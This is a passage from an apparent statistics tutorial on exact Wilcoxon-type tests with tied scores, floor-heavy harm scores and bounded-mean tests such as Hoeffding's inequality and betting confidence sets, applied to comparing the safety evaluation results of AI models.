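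The approximation can also make p-values too large. CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistical language R, automatically compares each package's current output with saved output from earlier versions. Its *Package Check Results for Maintainer ‘Peter Dalgaard’* (2025) shows that switching from the approximation to the exact method lowered the p-values for two datasets with ties, from 0.0178 to 0.0151 and from 0.0349 to 0.0260.

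Ties can also make the distribution of W lopsided when the groups differ in size, as they do in the blood pressure data. Of the 1,365 possible assignments, 74 put the treated group's rank sum at least as far above its mean as the observed value, and 61 put it at least that far below. Hothorn and Hornik's (2026) software manual, *Exact Distributions for Rank and Permutation Tests*, defines the two-sided p-value by counting both sets of assignments, which here gives 135/1,365, or 0.099. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.108.

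An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by running both models the same number of times. Swapping the labels A and B then turns every assignment into its mirror image, so the distribution is symmetric regardless of ties, and the two definitions agree.

### The shift algorithm

For a few runs, a computer can list every assignment. The shift algorithm, which Bernd Streitberg and Joachim Röhmel published in 1986, also gives the exact distribution, but much faster.

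1. Double the midranks to remove the halves. The eight runs become 5, 5, 5, 5, 12, 12, 12 and 16.
2. Set up a table with a row for each number of runs that could go to B and a column for each possible sum. Put a 1 in row 0, column 0, because there is one way to choose no runs, and zeros everywhere else.
3. Take the first run, whose doubled midrank is 5. Copy the table, shift the copy down one row and right five columns, and add it to the original. The original counts the selections that leave this run out, and the shifted copy counts those that include it.
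4. Repeat for the other runs, shifting each time by that run's doubled midrank.
5. Read off row 4, which counts the selections of four runs, and halve the sums to get back to W.

The eighth and last run has a doubled midrank of 16. At that stage, row 3 holds the selections of three runs from the first seven, and shifting the row by 16 adds the eighth run to each selection.

| Doubled sum | 20 | 27 | 31 | 34 | 38 | 41 | 45 | 52 |
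|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 before the last run | 1 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3, shifted by 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Row 4 after the last run | 1 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 4 | 12 | 1 |

The observed W of 22.5 corresponds to a doubled sum of 45, and the last two columns contain the 13 assignments in the p-value.

Ekvall, Höhle and Käll (2020), in *Parallelized calculation of permutation tests*, write the same step as a formula. If Nᵢ(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the first i runs with sum s, and aᵢ is the whole number attached to run i, then

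Nᵢ(s, j) = Nᵢ₋₁(s, j) + Nᵢ₋₁(s − aᵢ, j − 1).

The running time depends on the size of the table, which grows far more slowly than the number of assignments. Sills's polynomial method is the same calculation in algebraic form. For these runs, the polynomial is (1 + zq^2.5)⁴(1 + zq⁶)³(1 + zq⁸), and multiplying by each factor is equivalent to one shift and addition.

The algorithm needs whole numbers, but they don't have to be ranks. If each run's score is a count of harmful responses, the evaluator can use the counts directly and get an exact permutation test of the difference in averages. Hothorn describes two ways to convert the scores in van der Waerden's test, which are not whole numbers. Multiplying them by a large factor and rounding gives a close approximation. Mapping them to whole numbers from 1 to N with roughly the same spacing gives a slightly different test that is still exact.

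The signed-rank test needs only one row, because any number of differences can be positive. In *Study and implementation of Streitberg-Röhmel “shift” algorithm in R*, Belhouari and Lamothe show that for three differences with ranks 1, 2 and 3, the sums from 0 to 6 occur 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Their program took less than a thousandth of a second on average for ten pairs, 1.7 seconds for 500 and more than three minutes for 2,000. Most evaluations that compare the models prompt by prompt can therefore use exact p-values.

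### What R, SciPy and other software do

The same tied scores can give different p-values in different programs. These are the results for the three-level example.

| Method | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, using midranks (R from version 4.6.0) | 0.186 | 0.371 |
| Normal approximation with tie and continuity corrections (older R, SciPy "auto") | 0.103 | 0.206 |
| Normal approximation with tie correction only | 0.077 | 0.155 |
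| Distribution for untied data (SciPy "exact") | 0.171 | 0.343 |

R's standard function, wilcox.test, used to switch to the normal approximation whenever scores tied, which Sills criticised. Version 4.6.0, released on 24 April 2026 (Hyde, 2026, *What's New in R 4.6.0?*), added an exact calculation for ties, credited to contributions by Torsten Hothorn in the release notes (R Project, *R v4.6.0*). According to the current help page, the R Core Team's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the function uses the shift algorithm for ties and computes exact p-values by default for samples of fewer than 50 values. Rerunning an old analysis in a new version may therefore give a different p-value from the same data. The function prints U under the name W, so the three-level example appears as W = 12.5.

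The documentation for SciPy, a scientific library for Python, warns that the "exact" option of the mannwhitneyu function makes no correction for ties and gives no warning when they occur. The option uses the distribution for untied scores, which has no value at U = 12.5. The source code drops the fraction, so the function looks up U = 12 and returns 12/70 instead of 13/70.

The error is sometimes large enough to change the conclusion. Suppose five runs of A score 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and five runs of B score 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. SciPy's "exact" option gives a one-sided p-value of 12/252, or 0.048. The correct value is 15/252, or 0.060, because there are 15 ways to choose which two of the six runs that scored 2 go to B. The option can also give a p-value that is too large. If W had been 20.5 in the three-level example, the option would have returned 0.34 instead of the correct 0.24.

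SciPy's default setting, "auto", uses the normal approximation whenever there are ties, however few runs there are. Without ties, it uses the approximation only if both models have more than eight runs. For small samples with ties, the documentation suggests passing a PermutationMethod object instead, which makes the function shuffle the actual scores. An evaluator should do this for any comparison of a few runs that contains a tie.

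The NAG numerical library has a separate routine for exact p-values with ties, so the user has to call the right one. The R package DiscreteTests added the shift algorithm in August 2026. Its *NEWS* (2026) lists two critical fixes in September, both to normal approximations. One corrected code that used the variance instead of the standard deviation. *R 4.6.1 is released* (Dalgaard, 2026) lists a similar fix in R, where an optional, refined approximation was missing a factor. None of these errors affected the exact calculations, but reports should still state the software version and the method.

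Rounding errors can also make a program miss ties. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so two runs with the same average can appear to differ if the program adds their scores in different orders. *Inconsistencies in wilcox.test*, a message to R's developers, discusses a paired comparison of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. All three differences should be 0.1, but R found no ties.

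In May 2026, the R Project (2026) changed the default in the development version so that the function compares numbers to only seven significant digits. In any software, the evaluator can avoid the problem by ranking whole-number counts or rounding the averages before the test.

### Mid-p-values, random tie-breaking and fuzzy p-values

Because W takes so few values, exact tests are usually more cautious than their nominal level. Several methods try to recover the lost power. The simplest is the mid-p-value, which counts only half of the assignments that equal the observed result:

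mid-p = P(W > w) + ½P(W = w).

In the three-level example, this is (1 + 6)/70, or 0.10, instead of 0.186. On the original scale, it lowers the two-sided p-value from 4/70 (0.057) to 3/70 (0.043), which would make the result significant.

The mid-p-value does not guarantee a false positive rate of 5% or less. With three runs per model and complete separation, the two-sided mid-p-value is exactly 0.05, but identical models separate completely 10% of the time. An evaluator who rejects at 0.05 would therefore have a 10% false positive rate. The table compares the actual false positive rates of the two methods for untied scores.

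| Runs per model | Size with the exact p-value | Size with the mid-p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The ordinary p-value is never more than twice the mid-p-value, so the size of a mid-p test at the 5% level can't exceed 10%. The excess over 5% is small with four or five runs, and some evaluators may accept it, but with three runs the mid-p-value is misleading. The R package coin can calculate the true size of either method for the observed ties, using the functions described in its *Computation of the p-Value, Mid-p-Value, p-Value Interval and Test Size*.

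Random tie-breaking keeps the guarantee. The evaluator puts the tied runs in a random order, gives them separate ranks and uses the ordinary test for untied data. The test is exact because every set of ranks for B is still equally likely under the null hypothesis. However, the result depends on the random order. The table shows the possible results for the three-level example.

| W after breaking ties | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
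|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided p | 0.343 | 0.243 | 0.171 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Probability | 1/12 | 2/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 |

Two evaluators with identical data could report p-values of 0.03 and 0.34. A dishonest or careless evaluator could repeat the random draw until the result was significant, which would take 12 attempts on average. If evaluators use this method at all, they should fix the random seed before they see the scores.

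Hoeffding's randomised test uses a random draw only when W falls on the borderline. In the three-level example, a size of exactly 5% corresponds to 3.5 assignments. The test always rejects at W = 26, which covers one assignment. The other 2.5 must come from the 12 assignments with W = 22.5, so the test rejects at 22.5 with probability 2.5/12, or 0.21.

Charles Geyer and Glen Meeden proposed in 2005 that researchers report this probability and skip the random draw. *FRCI* (2026), which describes an R package for such methods, gives the general formula. For the eight runs, an evaluator using a one-sided 5% test would report that it rejects with probability 0.21 on the three-level scale and 1 on the original scale.

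The same idea gives a fuzzy p-value, which is a range of values instead of a single number. Its lower end is the proportion of assignments with a W above the observed one, and its upper end is the ordinary exact p-value. In the three-level example, it is spread evenly from 1/70 to 13/70 (0.014 to 0.186). Of this range, 21% is below 0.05, which matches the randomised test's probability of rejecting. The middle of the range is the mid-p-value. Geyer (2026) applies this approach to the sign test and both Wilcoxon tests in *Design of the Fuzzy Rank Tests Package*.

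A safety report usually has to give a decision, and "reject with probability 0.21" isn't one. The ordinary exact p-value is the better main result because it needs no random draw and keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. When there are many ties, the fuzzy range can be a useful addition because its width shows how much of the p-value comes from the coarseness of the scale.

### Zero differences in paired data

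Ties cause an additional problem for the signed-rank test, which compares two models prompt by prompt. When both models get the same score on a prompt, the difference is zero. This is common in safety evaluations, since two well-behaved models refuse most of the same prompts. A zero has no sign to flip, so it adds no new sign patterns. The test needs at least six nonzero differences to reach two-sided significance at the 5% level, no matter how many prompts there are.

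Wilcoxon discarded the zero differences and ranked the rest. In 1959, John Pratt proposed ranking all the differences by size, zeros included, and then discarding the zeros. If three of ten prompts have zero differences, the smallest nonzero difference gets rank 4 under Pratt's rule and rank 1 under Wilcoxon's. Both rules give exact p-values under the usual assumption of symmetry, because the evaluator flips only the signs of the nonzero differences.

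Pratt objected that Wilcoxon's rule can turn evidence against a claim into evidence for it. Suppose an evaluator compares A and B on 12 prompts. B scores higher on ten, by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points, scores 11 points lower on another, and ties with A on the last. Under Wilcoxon's rule, the two-sided p-value is 110/2,048, or 0.054, so the evaluator can't conclude that B is more harmful.

If B had instead scored half a point lower than A on that last prompt, B would look slightly safer, but the p-value would fall to 0.042 and B would count as significantly more harmful. This happens because the extra nonzero difference doubles the number of sign patterns, which outweighs the small change in the rank sum. Under Pratt's rule, the p-value rises from 0.038 with the tie to 0.042 without it, so the evidence against B weakens, as it should.

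Pratt's rule sometimes gives a larger p-value than Wilcoxon's. For ten prompts with differences of 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, +3, +4, +5, +6 and +7, the one-sided p-value is 5/128, or 0.039, under Wilcoxon's rule and 8/128, or 0.063, under Pratt's. Pratt's rule raises every nonzero rank by the same amount, which makes the ranks proportionally closer and gives the two small negative differences more weight. With 188 zeros among 200 prompts, the nonzero differences get ranks from 189 to 200, and the test does little more than count how many are positive.

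The two rules agree if all the nonzero differences have the same size. In the earlier example where the models disagreed on 12 of 200 prompts, all 12 nonzero differences get the same midrank, so the test only counts signs and gives the same p-value as McNemar's exact test.

R is switching to Pratt's rule in stages. According to the R Core Team, R has used the rule for exact p-values since version 4.6.0 but will use it for the normal approximation only from version 4.7.0. By default, version 4.6 therefore applies Pratt's rule to a list of 49 prompts and Wilcoxon's to a list of 50. DiscreteTests also made Pratt's rule its default in August 2026, but users can still choose Wilcoxon's.

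The choice can move a p-value across the 5% threshold in either direction, so evaluators should make it before they see the scores. Pratt's rule is the better default because it avoids the anomaly with the 12 prompts. The sign-flip test on the average difference needs no rule for zeros, because a zero adds nothing to the average whichever sign it gets. With any of these tests, evaluators should also report how many prompts gave no difference, because the p-values depend only on the prompts where the models differed and, under Pratt's rule, on the shift in their ranks.

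## Scores that pile up at the end of the scale

In safety evaluations, most ties fall at the floor, the lowest value the scale allows. A run in which the model refuses every harmful prompt has a harm score of zero, and a safe model has many such runs. These ties leave few runs that a rank test can put in order, and they move the relative effect θ towards ½ even if one model's failures are much worse than the other's. But a scale with both a floor and a ceiling allows valid tests of a difference in average harm for any shape of distribution, which are impossible on an unlimited scale.

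### Why harm scores gather at the floor

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this mostly works when the requests are direct. In its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic compares five of its models on harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds to each conversation), 94.67% to 97.09% of responses were harmless. On the company's consumer site, which uses a system prompt, the range was 98.54% to 99.54%. Across both settings, the share of harmful responses ranged from 0.46% to 5.33%.

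Older tests also become too easy as models improve, which researchers call saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Four successive models scored 0.649, 0.971, 0.998 and 1.000, where 1 means the model resisted every attack. Two months later, OpenAI had dropped this test because recent models saturate it, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On another test, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99%. A Stanford catalogue of benchmarks also marks a well-known refusal test as saturated, in an entry (Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*) that covers 81 models and 450 prompts.

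Which end of the scale the scores pile up at depends on the subject. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, gave 20 commercial models 25 prompts in each of ten areas. On average, 95.7% of responses about misinformation were safe, but only 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation were. Scores in an area like privacy and impersonation can pile up at the ceiling instead of the floor. The arithmetic is the same with the order reversed, but a ceiling also hides how severe the worst failures are.

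Even when harmful responses are rare, many runs will have none only if the list of prompts is short. The table shows the expected share of runs with no harmful responses, assuming every prompt has the same independent chance of producing one. The rates are the highest and lowest from Anthropic's comparison, and the 0.01% implied by OpenAI's score of 99.99%.

| Harmful responses | 25 prompts | 100 prompts | 500 prompts |
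|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33% | 25% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.46% | 89% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

Campbell, a statistician, describes data in which zeros are real "non-occurrences" and not small values that the instrument failed to register. A refusal is a zero of this kind, since the response contains no harm to measure. But a whole run can score zero because it has too few prompts to detect a low rate of compliance. A model that complies with one request in 200 and one that complies with one in 20,000 will both usually score zero on 25 prompts, and only a longer list of prompts would distinguish them.

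Harder prompts also move scores off the floor. OpenAI now uses conversations in which its existing models did not respond well, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such prompts can also bias a comparison between an old model and a new one. In the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI explains that two earlier models were expected to do worse on some jailbreak prompts because attackers had written them to defeat earlier models. An exact p-value does not remove this bias, because it would correctly show that the older model does worse on prompts chosen to make older models fail.

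### Five runs each, mostly at the floor

Rank tests have trouble when several runs score exactly at the bound of a scale, because those runs are tied and no rescaling can put them in order. The bound alone does not affect the test. The eight scores in the earlier example ran from 12 to 30, and their p-value is the same whether the scale ends at 100 or has no upper limit.

Suppose an evaluator runs each model five times and only k of the ten runs score above the floor, all of them B's. This is the strongest evidence against B that k runs can give. The runs at the floor share a midrank, so B's rank sum is highest whenever B has all k of the higher runs, regardless of which 5 − k of the 10 − k floor runs are also B's. The one-sided p-value is therefore C(10 − k, 5 − k)/252, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

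| Runs above the floor, all from B | Assignments | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

If B has three harmful runs out of five and A has none, the difference is not significant even in a one-sided test, whether the three runs scored 1 or 100. In this situation the rank test depends only on how many runs scored above the floor, so Fisher's exact test on those counts gives the same p-values.

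The test will therefore often miss large differences. Suppose all of A's runs score at the floor, and each of B's runs has a 50% chance of being harmful and scoring above it. With five runs per model, two-sided significance requires at least four harmful runs from B, which happens only 19% of the time. With ten runs per model, five harmful runs are enough, and the chance of detecting the difference rises to 62%.

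The order of the scores above the floor affects the p-value only if both models have runs there. Suppose B has four runs above the floor and A has one. The one-sided p-value is 6/252, or 0.024, if A's run is the lowest of those five, and 36/252, or 0.14, if it is the highest.

### The pull of θ towards ½

More runs make the test more powerful, but they don't change θ, and a pile-up brings θ close to ½. Suppose a share f of each model's runs sits at the floor. Let θ′ be the relative effect above the floor, the chance that a harmful run of B scores higher than a harmful run of A, counting ties as half. A random pair of runs, one from each model, then falls into one of four cases.

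| Run of A | Run of B | Probability | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the floor | At the floor | f² | ½ |
| At the floor | Above | f(1 − f) | 1 |
| Above | At the floor | f(1 − f) | 0 |
| Above | Above | (1 − f)² | θ′ |

Multiplying each probability by its points and adding them up gives

θ = ½ + (1 − f)²(θ′ − ½).

Only pairs in which both runs score above the floor give information about severity. If 80% of each model's runs are at the floor, only 4% of pairs are of this kind. Even if B's harmful runs score higher than A's 90% of the time, θ is ½ + 0.04 × 0.4, or 0.516. By the normal approximation, an evaluator would need about 2,500 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided rank-sum test.

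The models usually leave the floor at different rates. If A does so in a share a of its runs and B in a share b, the same calculation gives

θ = ½ + (b − a)/2 + ab(θ′ − ½).

The last two terms also appear in an efficiency formula in *Truncated Rank-Based Tests for Two-Part Models with Excessive Zeros* (Wang, Chen and Li, 2021). When a and b are small, their product is much smaller than either, so θ depends mostly on how often each model leaves the floor. Suppose A leaves it in 30% of runs and B in 20%, but every harmful run of B is worse than every harmful run of A. Then θ is 0.48, which slightly favours B.

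### Why a shift makes no sense near a bound

Several methods in the earlier sections assume that B's distribution is A's distribution shifted up or down by a fixed amount. This can't be true of two models that both have runs at the floor. If 80% of A's runs score 0, shifting A's distribution up by five points would mean that 80% of B's runs score exactly 5 and none score 0. Shifting it down would require negative scores.

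An average near the end of the scale also limits how far the scores can spread. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model with an average of 1 can't have a standard deviation above 10, while a model with an average of 20 can have one of up to 40. Two models with different averages near the bottom of the scale will therefore rarely have distributions of the same shape.

The usual estimate of a shift is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, the median of all the differences between a run of B and a run of A. In the eight-run example it was 9 points. When many runs score at the floor, a change in one run can change the estimate sharply. Suppose all five A runs score 0 and B's runs score 0, 0, 40, 60 and 80. Ten of the 25 differences are zero, and the median is 40. If B's third run had scored 0 instead of 40, 15 differences would be zero and the median would be 0, while the difference between the averages would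 only fall from 36 points to 28. If 80% of each model's runs are at the floor, at least 64% of the differences are zero, so with enough runs the estimate is zero however severe the failures are.

The test fails more dangerously if we first subtract five from each of B's scores, as in the earlier method for showing that B is less than five points worse than A. If all ten runs scored 0, B's scores all become −5, below every one of A's, and the one-sided p-value is 0.004. Subtracting 0.001 gives the same p-value, so ten zeros would seem to prove that B is less than a thousandth of a point worse. But if each run had 20 prompts, B's 100 harmless responses are compatible with a compliance rate of up to about 3%.

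The false positive rate can be very high. Suppose A always scores 0, while B scores 0 in 80% of its runs and 50 in the rest. B is 10 points worse on average, twice the margin. B still passes the test whenever at most one of its five runs scores above 0, which happens 74% of the time.

### Two-part tests

A two-part test treats the floor separately. It compares how often each model's scores leave the floor and how high they go when they do. Peter Lachenbruch proposed the approach in 1976. The version in *Application of Two-Part Statistics for Comparison of Sequence Variant Counts*, a study of genetic data, uses the statistic

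X² = Z² + V²,

where Z is the standardised difference between the two shares of nonzero scores, and V is the standardised rank sum of the nonzero scores alone. In large samples, X² exceeds 5.99 in 5% of comparisons between identical distributions. If Z and V are both 1.8, X² is 6.48 and the result is significant, although neither part would be on its own. If the models differ in only one respect, that part has to reach 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96.

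The cutoff of 5.99 assumes that the two parts are independent, and Wang and colleagues doubt that this is true of their own data on gut bacteria. A permutation test of X² avoids the assumption, but it doesn't help in a comparison of five runs where all of A's scores are zero, because the test then has no nonzero scores from A to rank against B's. Two-part tests are more useful when the units are hundreds of independent prompts.

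Squaring both parts also removes their signs. If B leaves the floor less often but scores higher when it does, both parts add to X², and the test can reject the null hypothesis without showing which model is safer. Follmann, Fay and Proschan (2007), in *Chop-lump Tests for Vaccine Trials*, note that the test has its greatest power advantage when the two effects go in opposite directions like this. A safety report should therefore give the two parts separately, with their signs.

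Comparing severity only among harmful responses can favour the more harmful model. Suppose models A and B each give an answer rated 5 to the same ten prompts, and B also gives an answer rated 2 to ten prompts that A refuses. The average rating of harmful answers is 5 for A and 3.5 for B, so B looks milder even though it is worse on ten prompts and better on none.

Follmann and colleagues simulated the same error for an HIV vaccine. Their imaginary vaccine did nothing except cause extra infections with low levels of virus. When it caused 10% more infections, a t-test among infected people showed a benefit in 30% of simulated trials. When it caused 20% more, the test showed a benefit in 73%. In his slides, Gleiss (2013) pairs a two-part rank test with a Hodges–Lehmann estimate for the nonzero scores alone. This avoids the jumps caused by zeros, but the same selection effect can distort the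 estimate.

Some evaluators compare only the frequency of harm. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI forecast how many of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rules, for example 8.6 for harassment. It used Fisher's exact test at the 10% level to compare these rates with the previous model's. The rate of forbidden sexual content rose significantly, from 0.05% to 0.07%, although OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories. Because both rates are so close to zero, an evaluator would need about 185,000 responses from each model for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the same level.

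### Removing the shared zeros

Another approach keeps a single ranking but removes zeros that carry no information about the difference between the models. Alfred Hallstrom's truncated Wilcoxon test, published in 2010, removes as many zeros as possible, the same number from each group, and ranks the remaining scores. Follmann and colleagues had proposed nearly the same procedure, called the "chop-lump" test. Wang and colleagues extended Hallstrom's version to groups of unequal size by removing the same proportion from each.

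For example, suppose A scores 0 in all five runs and B scores 0, 0, 40, 60 and 80. B has two zeros, so the evaluator removes two from each model, leaving A with three zeros and B with 40, 60 and 80. An ordinary rank-sum test on these six scores would give a one-sided p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, but this is wrong because the evaluator used the labels to decide which scores to remove. The correct method is to shuffle the labels of all ten runs and repeat the removal for each assignment. This gives 21/252, or 0.083, the same as before, because truncation can't add evidence when only one model ever scores above zero.

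It helps when both models leave the floor about equally often, but one goes higher. Follmann and colleagues simulated trials with 8,500 volunteers, about 2.1% of whom became infected. The vaccine prevented no infections but reduced the amount of virus in infected people tenfold. With one-sided tests at the 2.5% level, the results were:

| Test | Share of trials that detected the benefit |
|---|---|
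| Ordinary Wilcoxon | 2.5% |
| t-test on all volunteers | 37% |
| Truncated (chop-lump) Wilcoxon | 94% |
| t-test on infected volunteers only | 100% |

The ordinary Wilcoxon test detected a large effect no more often than it would have reported one by chance. The t-test on infected volunteers did best, but it also favoured the harmful vaccine. The truncated test declared that vaccine beneficial in less than 2% of trials. When about 90% of volunteers were infected, as in a simulated malaria trial, truncation made almost no difference to power (87% against 86%).

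In the earlier example, with 80% of runs at the floor and a θ′ of 0.9, the efficiency formula of Wang and colleagues implies that the truncated test is about 18 times as efficient as the ordinary one. It would need about 140 runs per model instead of 2,500. Truncation helps less if the models differ only in how often they leave the floor. Follmann and colleagues show that the ordinary test is then at least as powerful in large samples, although the natural choice is to directly compare each model's share of runs above the floor.

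Truncation can also reduce power when one group has a higher frequency but a lower severity than the other. Wang and colleagues consider this very unlikely for gut bacteria, but it is quite plausible for AI models. One model might often give mildly harmful answers, while another refuses almost everything but complies fully when a jailbreak works. Any test that combines frequency and severity into one number has to weigh one against the other, and the evaluator should decide how before seeing the scores.

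The approximate p-values for the truncated test are slightly too small in small samples. With groups of 20 and 30, Wang and colleagues found a false positive rate of 5.4% at a nominal 5%, and 0.22% at a nominal 0.1%. They recommend permutation for samples this small. The R function described in *Modified Wilcoxon rank test (ZIW) for zero-inflated data* has an option for this, and Follmann and colleagues provide an R package, choplump, for their version of the test.

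### What a bounded scale makes possible

An evaluator who wants both frequency and severity to count can compare average harm. Rank tests can't do this without further assumptions, and on an unlimited scale no distribution-free test can do it usefully. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that if a test of an average keeps its false positive rate at 5% for every distribution with a finite average, its power is never above 5%.

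A very rare, very large value can change the average without showing up in the data. Suppose an evaluator measures harm as money lost, with no upper limit, and a change to the model makes one run in a million lose a trillion dollars. The average loss rises by about a million dollars, but a few runs of the changed model will almost certainly look just like runs of the original. So a test that rarely rejects a hypothesis about the average for one model must also rarely reject it for the other. Since a change like this can produce any average, no data can rule any of them out.

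Solving this requires a ceiling on the scores as well as a floor. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, argues that if scores can't be negative but have no ceiling, no useful upper limit on their average exists without further assumptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one run in a million moves the average by at most a millionth.

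The t-test does not have this guarantee even on a bounded scale, because its interval has zero width when all the scores are zero. If a model scores 0 in 95% of runs and 1 in the rest, five runs will all score 0 about 77% of the time.

### The price of a guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives a simple test that is valid for any bounded scores. If each model has n independent scores between 0 and 1, and B's true average is no higher than A's, the probability that B's observed average exceeds A's by t or more is at most

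exp(−nt²).

Setting this to 5% gives t = √(ln 20/n). With five runs per model, the observed averages must differ by at least 77% of the scale to be significant in a one-sided test. With 100 runs per model, they must still differ by at least 17%.

Hoeffding's inequality requires many responses because it allows for the widest possible spread, with half the scores at each end of the scale. The true spread is much smaller near the floor. In Anthropic's comparison without a system prompt, the best and worst models differed by 2.42 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 5,100 independent responses per model for a gap of this size to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. The normal approximation, which estimates the spread from the observed rates, requires about 360.

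The economist Karl Schlag found a way to apply tests for yes-or-no data to scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator randomly replaces each score x with a 1, with probability x, and otherwise with a 0. This leaves the true average unchanged, so Fisher's exact test can compare the resulting counts. The evaluator repeats this many times and rejects if, say, at least half of the repetitions are significant at the 2.5% level. If B is no worse than A, the expected share of significant repetitions is at most 2.5%, so the share can reach one half at most 5% of the time. With five runs each and all of A's at the floor, B's runs would have to score about 0.69 each for the test to reject, compared with 0.77 under Hoeffding's inequality.

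A more recent approach adapts to the observed spread by treating the test as a series of bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, use it to build confidence intervals for a single average. For every possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. Each score x multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(x − m). The gambler chooses λ before seeing x and can't bet so much that the money could become negative.

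If m is the true average, each bet is fair, and the money has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The 95% confidence set therefore contains every m for which the money has not reached 20 dollars. For example, if a gambler always bets as much as possible on scores below m, and n runs all score 0, the money grows to 1/(1 − m)ⁿ dollars. After five zeros, this rules out averages above 0.45, compared with 0.55 from the one-sided Hoeffding limit. After 100 zeros, the betting limit is 0.03 and the Hoeffding limit is 0.12. No valid method could give a lower limit than betting here, because a model that scores 1 with probability m and otherwise 0 would produce n zeros with probability (1 − m)ⁿ.

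To compare two models, the evaluator can pair each run of B with a run of A and bet on the difference d = B − A. If the evaluator stakes everything on B being worse, each pair multiplies the money by 1 + d. The table shows how large d must be for one-sided significance at the 5% level if d is the same in every pair.

| Runs per model | Hoeffding's inequality | Betting, with the same difference in every pair |
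|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The last column is a best case. Real differences vary, and a single pair in which A scores 1 and B scores 0 would lose all the gambler's money. Smaller bets avoid this, but the money grows more slowly. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) stresses that the width of the intervals depends mainly on the betting strategy, and that a computer has to find their endpoints numerically because no simple formula exists.

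With five runs per model, both methods can detect only an enormous difference in average harm. Betting becomes useful from about ten runs. With betting, evaluators who add runs gradually can also check the result after every pair and stop whenever they like without raising the false positive rate, because the 5% limit covers the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars.

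## When the concern is rare, severe failures

A model can score better than another in almost every run and still be more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B ten times each on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are worse. All ten runs of A score near 20. Nine runs of B score near 10, and one scores 100. A rank-sum test on these scores gives strong evidence that B is safer.

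B's runs have ranks 1 to 9 and rank 20, so W is 65, ten above its lowest possible value of 55. Every assignment with a W of 65 or less comes from taking ranks 1 to 10 and raising some of them by a total of at most 10. The number of ways to raise them by a total of s is the number of ways to write s as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. For s from 0 to 10, these numbers are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 22, 30 and 42, which add up to 139. The one-sided p-value is 139/184,756, or 0.0008.

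The arithmetic is right, and B does score lower in 90 of the 100 pairs of runs. But the test doesn't account for how far B's worst run lies above the rest. If a second B run scored 100, B's average would be 28 against A's 20, yet the result would still be significant in B's favour (W = 75, two-sided p = 0.023). It would lose significance only with a third such run (p = 0.14).

Whether B is more dangerous depends on how much harm a score of 100 represents. If harm is proportional to the score, B is worse on average once more than one run in nine scores 100. If a score of 100 represents something a thousand times as bad as a score of 20, one such run in 2,000 is enough. The evaluator has to decide how bad the worst outcomes are, because no statistical test can determine that.

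A run's average score can also hide a severe failure that the evaluator would see in the individual responses. With 200 prompts per run, one response rated 100 instead of 0 raises the average by half a point. Most methods for rare failures therefore analyze individual prompts or responses, and they need hundreds or thousands of them.

### How many observations a rare failure needs

Suppose B behaves like A, except that 2% of its scores are catastrophic and higher than anything A produces. A random score from B is then higher than a random score from A half the time in 98% of cases and always in the other 2%, so the relative effect θ is 0.98 × ½ + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51.

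Gottfried Noether's formula from 1987 gives the total number of observations the rank-sum test needs:

N = (z_α + z_β)² / (12c(1 − c)(θ − ½)²),

where c is the share of observations that come from A. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842. With equal groups, the formula gives 6.18/(3 × 0.01²), or about 20,600 observations. By contrast, a worked example in the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/pownp* has a θ of 0.25 and needs only 42 observations, even for a two-sided test.

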